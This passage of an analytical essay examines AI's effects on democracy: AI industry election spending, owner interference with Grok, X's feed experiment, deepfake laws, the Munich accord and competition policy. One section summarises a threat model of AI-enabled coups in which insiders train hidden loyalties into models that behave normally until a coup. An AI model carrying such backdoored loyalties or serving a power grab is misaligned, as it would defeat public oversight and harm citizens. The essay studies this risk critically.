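The two networks spent the most on the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th District, which took more than 40% of their primary spending. Alex Bores, a state assembly member, had co-written New York's RAISE Act, which regulates AI developers. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Despite Public First's larger spending, Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety and was hardly an opponent of regulation. Bores thought the spending had drawn attention to AI as an issue, according to Bot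 Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

In the general election, the network spent more on South Carolina's Senate seat than on any other competitive race. Two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million backing the Republican, Darline Graham. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. The nickname suggests that closeness to the industry had become a liability. On the same night, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, which shows that citizens could still refuse what the companies wanted when they voted on it directly.

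White found that most of the AI and crypto money in competitive races went to candidates who lost. As with the AI-made ads in Texas, the defeats don't prove that the money had no effect. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that Democrats won control of Congress, which means many Republicans would have lost whoever paid for their advertising.

Money may have more influence in primaries, because fewer people vote and party loyalty can't decide the result. Crypto groups spent $48.5 million on competitive primaries, including $30.8 million backing winners, but their main super PAC, Fairshake, was on the losing side in three of its four competitive general election races. Donors also choose candidates who look likely to win, so the difference could reflect their choices as much as their influence.

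Winning seats is only one purpose of the money. Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats, where it could hardly affect the result but could earn the goodwill of future members of Congress. Sledge says another purpose is to build a large fund to punish candidates who support regulation and reward those who don't. Stan (2026) reports in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* that AI super PACs wanted to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who push them.

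If that threat works, a legislator drops a bill before anyone votes on it, and election results don't show the effect. Measuring deterrence would mean comparing what legislators proposed before and after the money arrived, ideally alongside legislators who faced no such threat. The 2026 results have probably weakened the threat, at least for now. White argues that much of the crypto lobby's leverage came from lawmakers' fear of its dominance, which has now diminished. In 2024 Fairshake took credit for the defeat of Ohio senator Sherrod Brown. In 2026 the industry spent $64 million trying to keep him out, but he won.

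Companies also influence laws outside elections. AI Now cites Washington state's facial recognition law, which passed with Microsoft's support. Many campaigners had wanted a ban on police use, but the law required audits and consultation instead. This case comes closer to showing a political effect than the midterm results do, although Microsoft's support doesn't prove that the legislature would otherwise have passed a ban.

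The rivalry between the networks makes it harder to argue that AI companies share a single interest. Anthropic's backing for Public First gave supporters of regulation money they would otherwise have lacked. But it also meant that people with a financial stake in AI were funding both sides of the public argument over regulating it.

### Owners of chatbots and feeds

An owner can also try to change public opinion directly. The clearest case is Grok, which Elon Musk's company xAI runs inside his social network, X. After Grok gave answers about "white genocide" in May 2025, xAI blamed an unauthorised change to its instructions. In July the company instructed Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if it could substantiate them. Within days Grok was praising Hitler, and xAI removed the instruction and apologised.

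Other changes to Grok were less conspicuous. For *How Elon Musk Is Remaking Grok in His Image*, The New York Times (2025) put political questions to successive versions of Grok and found that by July its answers to more than half had moved to the right. That month, Grok named misinformation and disinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilisation. Musk called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it, and the next day Grok's answer was low fertility rates.

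These episodes show that an owner can change a chatbot's political answers within a day. The persuasion experiments suggest that a chatbot can shift opinions when it argues for a position, but the episodes aren't evidence that users changed their minds.

There is direct evidence that feeds can affect people's opinions. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Germain Gauthier and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 experiment with nearly 5,000 American users of X. The researchers randomly assigned people to the algorithmic feed, in which X chooses and ranks posts, or to a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed, and measured their views after seven weeks. People who switched from the chronological to the algorithmic feed moved towards conservative positions on policy priorities, the criminal investigations into Donald Trump and the war in Ukraine. The researchers found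 no significant change in which party people identified with or how hostile they felt towards the other side.

Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect, apparently because the algorithm had promoted conservative posts and led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was switched off. This may also explain why earlier experiments that turned off the algorithms on Facebook and Instagram found no change in political attitudes.

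The X experiment is among the strongest evidence in the case against concentrated corporate power, because it measured an effect on political views outside the laboratory. But it covered only one platform, didn't measure votes, and doesn't show that Musk intended the result. An algorithm built to hold people's attention could favour one side without anyone planning it. Even so, a company shifted users' political opinions through a system they didn't control, and the shift would have been hard for anyone to detect without random assignment.

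### Replacing the people whom rulers need

Some AI safety researchers worry about a more extreme loss of public control. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar point out that nobody can seize or hold power without soldiers, officials and engineers, who can refuse to help. In August 1991, for instance, the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed after special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament. If AI systems could do the work of such people, a small group would need fewer of them to cooperate.

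Davidson and colleagues describe three ways this could happen. A leader could replace staff with AI systems that obey the leader rather than the law. Someone inside an AI company could train hidden loyalties into models that armies and ministries later adopt. Those systems would behave normally until the coup. Or a few people could have sole access to the most capable AI and use it to develop weapons, plan strategy or break into computer networks before anyone else could respond.

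No one has carried out such a coup, so unlike the X experiment, it can't count as observed harm. The argument also depends on AI becoming reliable enough to replace people in the army and the state. The risk matters because a group that no longer needed anyone's cooperation would be very hard to remove.

One objection is that governments are the greater danger, because they already command armies, police and prisons and can force companies to cooperate. Davidson and colleagues accept much of this, since their possible plotters include heads of state and military officers as well as company executives. If the objection is right, independent AI companies could check a would-be dictator, and putting AI under government control could remove that check.

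But concentration also makes a government's task easier, because the government has to win over or coerce only a few suppliers. Whittaker similarly warned in Hamburg that American companies control most of the world's cloud computing and its largest social networks, and that a more authoritarian US government could use them. On this view, reducing the danger means keeping control of AI spread among enough independent organizations that some of the people running it could refuse an unlawful order from a president or a chief executive.

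## What companies and governments did about each threat

AI companies have kept some of their promises about election fakes, and American courts have blocked several of the strictest state laws against such fakes. Competition authorities have done much more to study the large companies' hold on AI than to change it. Most measures against fakes need the companies' cooperation, but reducing concentration requires governments willing to confront those companies.

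### The Munich accord and the companies' own rules

At the Munich Security Conference in February 2024, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, TikTok and other companies announced *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024). They agreed to develop watermarks and other ways to identify AI-made content, assess their own models for risks, and try to detect fakes on their platforms. The aim was to intervene both when someone makes a fake and when it starts to reach voters.

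The accord was voluntary, its steps ran only through 2024, and each company applied it under its own policies. It covered deceptive images, audio and video but not written text, so it left out chatbots that argue with voters, although the experimental evidence that these chatbots change opinions is better than the evidence that fake videos do.

A year later, the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, reviewed what the 27 signatories said they had done. Its *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) reports that 85% gave some information to Senator Mark Warner, who had written to them, but fewer than half sent a progress report to the accord's website. Only 12 answered the Brennan Center's own request. Google gave details, including a €25 million contribution to a fact-checking fund, while X told Warner that its safety teams "remain alert" without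 describing what they did. The companies had not agreed on how to measure progress and outsiders could not audit them, so nobody could establish how many fakes the accord had stopped.

In March 2026, Warner asked 17 companies for new commitments. *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (Bernard, 2026) found that by June the three companies had published plans of varying detail. Meta's election statement had no information about safeguards in its own AI models, Microsoft did not appear to have updated its 2024 commitments, and xAI had no clear election policy.

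OpenAI restricted political campaigns the most. According to its *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), the company refused political advertising, banned the use of its tools for mass-produced campaign messages, and added invisible watermarks to its images. In October, it announced that ChatGPT would answer requests for pictures of election interference with cartoons rather than realistic images. People could still illustrate a political point, but viewers would be less likely to mistake the cartoon for a photograph.

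The Brennan Center tested such safeguards. Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, reports that six chatbots tested between February and August consistently refused to endorse false claims about elections. But every image, video and audio tool the researchers tried produced convincing fakes, such as a person stuffing a stack of ballots into a drop box. Most chatbots failed to recognise fakes, including ones they had made.

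When the researchers repeated the image tests in October, ChatGPT consistently produced cartoons. But Google's Gemini had dropped the visible watermark it used in the spring, and Meta AI made a fake executive order on postal voting that it had refused to make in April. The tests measured what the tools could produce, not what voters saw. They still show that voluntary safeguards are weak, because a company can remove one weeks before an election without breaking any binding commitment.

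### American rules and the courts

American regulators first tried to apply existing law. In February 2024, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) confirmed that limits on automated calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice" also cover AI-generated voices. The agency said it had made such calls illegal, but JD Supra points out that the ruling only applied the existing restrictions to them.

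The FCC didn't need that ruling to punish Steve Kramer, the consultant behind the Biden robocall. The 9,581 calls displayed the phone number of a household involved in the campaign to re-elect Biden. The FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024) based the $6 million fine on that misleading number, so a caller who had hired a human impersonator could have faced the same penalty.

Kramer admitted organising the calls, but his lawyers argued that the state's voter suppression law did not cover a primary the national party had not approved, and that the message never named Biden. Jurors acquitted him of all 22 criminal charges, Ramer reports in *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*. In November 2025, a federal judge in a civil case ordered him to pay $7,500 to each of three voters and banned him from repeating the scheme anywhere in the country. Kramer said he would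 pay neither the voters nor the FCC, according to Insurance Journal (2025). The authorities had more success with Lingo Telecom, which transmitted the calls and agreed to pay $1 million.

By August 2026, 29 states had election deepfake laws in effect, according to Axios' *Voters face uneven AI deepfake protections* (2026). Minnesota and Texas ban political deepfakes for a set period before an election, Maryland bans them all year, and the other states require disclosure. Courts had permanently blocked California's and Hawaii's laws.

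California's law banned digitally altered material that a reasonable person would take for genuine and that was likely to harm a candidate's prospects. Anyone who received it could sue. In its *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California accepted that the state has a compelling interest in protecting elections from deepfakes, but held that the law restricted far more speech than necessary. The law also punished fakes that harmed a candidate but not those that helped one.

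The judge suggested narrower options, such as banning false statements about when, where or how to vote, or allowing only candidates who had been harmed to sue. A ban on false voting information would cover some of the fakes that could most directly affect turnout, because they don't have to change anyone's opinion of a candidate, but it would leave out most of the attack ads of 2026. The judge also cited evidence that X's Community Notes, which users write, and the chatbot Grok could flag false content on a large scale. But Elon Musk's companies run both, and he has already intervened in Grok's political answers.

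The same judge struck down another California law requiring platforms to remove election deepfakes within 72 hours of a report. The Washington Examiner's *Court sides with Musk, X on California law restricting election-related AI deepfakes* reports that he relied on Section 230, a federal law that generally protects platforms from liability for users' posts. States therefore face different legal obstacles when restricting speakers than when putting duties on platforms.

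Courts can also block disclosure laws. In September 2026, a federal judge stopped Montana from enforcing its law against a former legislator and a political committee, Lutey (2026) reports in *Federal court blocks Montana’s AI campaign ad law*. An appeals court left Minnesota's ban in place during a lawsuit, but only because the legislator who challenged it had waited 16 months to seek an injunction, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026). The decision therefore doesn't show that such bans are constitutional.

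### European rules

The European Union relies more on duties that companies must meet before anyone sues. In March 2024, the European Commission issued election guidelines for platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The guidelines recommended labelling deepfakes, adjusting recommendation systems and preparing teams to respond quickly during campaigns. They were not binding, but they drew on the Digital Services Act, which requires these companies to reduce risks to elections and allows fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

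In December 2024, the European Commission opened an investigation into TikTok after Romania's constitutional court annulled a presidential election amid allegations of Russian interference. The concerns centred on coordinated accounts and TikTok's recommendations rather than deepfakes. The two threats overlap in cases like this, because an influence operation may depend on a dominant platform's algorithm to reach an audience.

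The AI Act's labelling duties came later. Since 2 August 2026, people and organisations must disclose that content is artificial when they publish deepfakes or AI-written text meant to inform the public on matters of public interest. Exceptions include text that a person has reviewed and for which someone takes editorial responsibility. Developers must also mark their systems' output in a machine-readable form. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) explains that systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply, and iMagazine's *AI Act od dziś z nowymi obowiązkami* (2026) reports that the marking duty took effect on schedule.

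It is too early to measure how the labelling rules affect elections. They should help platforms identify AI-generated content from companies that comply, but a propagandist can run an open-weight model privately or strip the marks from a file. Viewers who learn to expect labels may also trust an unlabelled fake more.

A separate EU regulation on political advertising has applied in full since October 2025. It requires ads to identify who paid for them and which election they concern, and it restricts the use of personal data to target voters. The regulation comes closer to addressing Meredith Whittaker's concern because it limits one use of the surveillance business model instead of only labelling the content that model distributes. Google and Meta responded by ending political advertising in the EU, saying the rules were unworkable. Their withdrawal closed a route for paid falsehoods, but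 every European party, including small ones that rarely appear on television, also lost a way to reach voters.

### "Big Disinfo" and the retreat from research

Joseph Bernstein challenged the assumptions behind many of these measures in "Bad News", a 2021 essay in Harper's Magazine. He used the name "Big Disinfo" for the researchers, journalists, foundations and policy groups that had made disinformation their subject after 2016. He argued that their alarm helped the platforms. Facebook tells advertisers that messages on its service change people's behaviour, and critics who claim that false posts easily change votes endorse the same idea. If the danger is bad content, the natural remedy is better moderation, which leaves the platforms in charge and makes them responsible for deciding what is true.

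The field experiments on political advertising support Bernstein's doubts, but the later experiments with chatbots do not. A company's interest in appearing persuasive also doesn't show that its products fail to persuade. The essay is therefore a good reason to demand evidence of effects, but not to assume there are none.

Republicans accused officials and researchers of pressing platforms to remove conservative opinions in the name of fighting disinformation. A House committee led by Jim Jordan demanded researchers' emails and testimony, and two Republican-led states joined several social media users in suing the federal government. In June 2024, the Supreme Court ruled that the plaintiffs lacked standing because they had not linked their injuries closely enough to the officials' actions. The court did not decide whether officials had acted unlawfully. Two months later, Mark Zuckerberg wrote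 to Jordan that the Biden administration had repeatedly pressured Meta over content about Covid-19, which gave part of the Republicans' accusation some support.

Bernstein thought disinformation research flattered the platforms. Republicans, who thought the researchers were conspiring with the platforms, did more to shrink the field through their political campaign. The Stanford Internet Observatory, which had tracked false claims about the 2020 election, lost most of its staff in 2024 after lawsuits and congressional demands, although Stanford denied that the observatory was closing. The State Department's Global Engagement Center, which countered foreign propaganda, shut that December when Congress did not renew it, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed its successor in April 2025.

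Other parts of the Trump administration also cut back work on foreign influence and disinformation. In February 2025, Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI's task force on foreign influence, and the federal cybersecurity agency put staff who worked on election disinformation on leave. In April, the National Science Foundation cancelled grants for research on misinformation.

Because these closures left fewer independent investigators, a low count of influence operations in 2026 is less reassuring than the same count would have been in 2020. More of what the public knows now comes from the companies. For example, OpenAI reported in October 2026 that Iranian operatives had used ChatGPT to write as seven invented journalists, whose stories appeared in real news outlets. OpenAI can see user behavior that outside researchers cannot, but it also decides which cases to publish.

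### Competition inquiries

Competition authorities can block mergers, prohibit exclusive deals and, in some cases, seek to break up a company. In July 2024, the European Commission, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority, the US Department of Justice and the US Federal Trade Commission issued a joint statement on competition in AI. They warned that a few companies could control chips, data and expertise, extend their existing dominance into AI, and use partnerships to weaken rivals. They set out principles, including fair dealing and letting different companies' products work together, but imposed no new obligations.

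The FTC examined the partnerships more closely, using orders issued in January 2024 to obtain information about Microsoft's investment in OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's investments in Anthropic. Its staff report of January 2025 found that the investors had gained shares of revenue and rights to be consulted or exercise some control, while the AI developers had to spend much of the money on their investors' cloud services. The staff warned that these terms could make it harder for developers to change suppliers and could give the investors sensitive information that competitors lacked, but the report ordered no remedy.

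Authorities have done little since then to undo the partnerships. In March 2025, the British authority decided it could not review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI as a merger, because Microsoft had influence over OpenAI but did not control it. It had already declined to investigate the Google and Amazon partnerships with Anthropic in depth. By the end of 2025, none of these inquiries had forced a cloud company to give up its stake in an AI developer.

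American courts imposed some limits on Google, but not on Meta, in older antitrust cases. In September 2025, a federal judge barred Google from making exclusive deals to distribute its search engine and its Gemini chatbot, and ordered it to share some search data with rivals. He refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser. One reason he went no further was that Google faced competition from AI chatbots. Two months later, another judge rejected the FTC's attempt to make Meta sell Instagram and WhatsApp, finding that Meta no longer held a monopoly in social networking.

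In December 2025, the European Commission opened investigations into whether Meta was shutting rival chatbots out of WhatsApp and whether Google was unfairly using publishers' work in its AI answers. The Google case bears directly on democracy because publishers need income to report the news. But competition law mainly protects markets. An authority could increase the number of strong AI companies from two to five, and all five might still lobby against the same law.

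### Public AI

Bruce Schneier, a security expert at Harvard, and the data scientist Nathan Sanders propose a public alternative to corporate AI, in addition to restraints on companies. In *Rewiring Democracy* (2025) and earlier essays, they argue that public bodies should build AI models, make them widely available and answer to citizens for how they work. Private companies could still sell their own. A school or ministry that disliked a company's prices, privacy terms or political answers could switch to a public model, which would put pressure on the company to improve them.

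In September 2025, two Swiss federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus, an open-weight language model. They trained it on text in more than 1,000 languages and published its code, its training methods and the means to reconstruct its training data. Outsiders can therefore study the origins of its answers much more closely than those of most commercial models, including many open-weight ones.

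Apertus shows that a small country can build a public model, but it hasn't yet shown that such a model reduces corporate power. Its larger version has 70 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and was less capable than the leading commercial systems when it was released. Its makers still depended on a private company for hardware, since they used a supercomputer full of Nvidia chips. And a public model can't do much to offset a company's influence over public debate if most people keep using ChatGPT.

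Public ownership also creates a risk, because a government that controls a widely used model could make it favour the ruling party, much as Musk's company changed Grok. Having universities rather than ministers run the model and publish how they trained it makes interference harder to carry out and easier to detect. But the government still pays for the computers and could withdraw the money.

### Do pledges about deepfakes protect corporate power?

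Whittaker's objection to laws that take the giant platforms as given suggests a more serious criticism of the Munich accord, that it diverted attention from the companies' power. For that to be true, the pledges would have to require little of the companies, let them judge themselves, and displace reforms that would require more.

The pledges cost the largest companies little. Google's €25 million for fact-checking was less than 0.01% of its parent company's revenue in 2024. OpenAI's refusal of political ads may cost it more, although it only began selling advertising in 2026. Cheap measures can still be useful. OpenAI probably spends little on turning realistic fakes into cartoons, but doing so closed a gap that the Brennan Center had found.

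Without audits, the companies did judge their own compliance with the accord. The EU's labelling rules have since weakened this part of the argument by making some of the companies' promises legal duties. In the United States, OpenAI supports two federal bills, one against deceptive AI content about candidates and one to produce guidance for election offices. Bernard notes that neither appears to place any burden on the companies whose models make the content.

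The evidence that action on one threat displaced action on the other is much weaker, since governments were clearly able to pursue both kinds of remedy at once. The FTC ordered companies to disclose their AI partnerships in January 2024, two weeks before the FCC's ruling on AI voices and three weeks before the Munich accord. The European Commission issued its election guidelines in March and joined the statement on competition in July. Warner, who pressed the companies for election pledges, told them in 2026 that voluntary efforts were "no substitute for comprehensive federal legislation" (Warner 2026, letter to Anthropic).

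Concern about disinformation could still have crowded out structural reform, because separate agencies can work in parallel but a legislature has time for only a few bills. If it had, the American retreat from disinformation work in 2025 should have made reform easier, yet Google kept Chrome and Meta kept Instagram. This is only a rough test, since judges decided both cases and the government had changed hands. Better evidence of crowding out would be a bill or an investigation that officials dropped because the companies had made pledges.

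Company lobbying is better evidence for the charge than the accord is. OpenAI supports rules for people who distribute deceptive content, while its president helps fund Leading the Future, which wants to override state AI laws. If both efforts succeed, AI companies will face fewer restrictions while campaigns that use AI deceptively face new ones. But the donations are the president's own, and OpenAI's support for a law against deepfakes doesn't prevent Congress from also limiting the power of AI companies.
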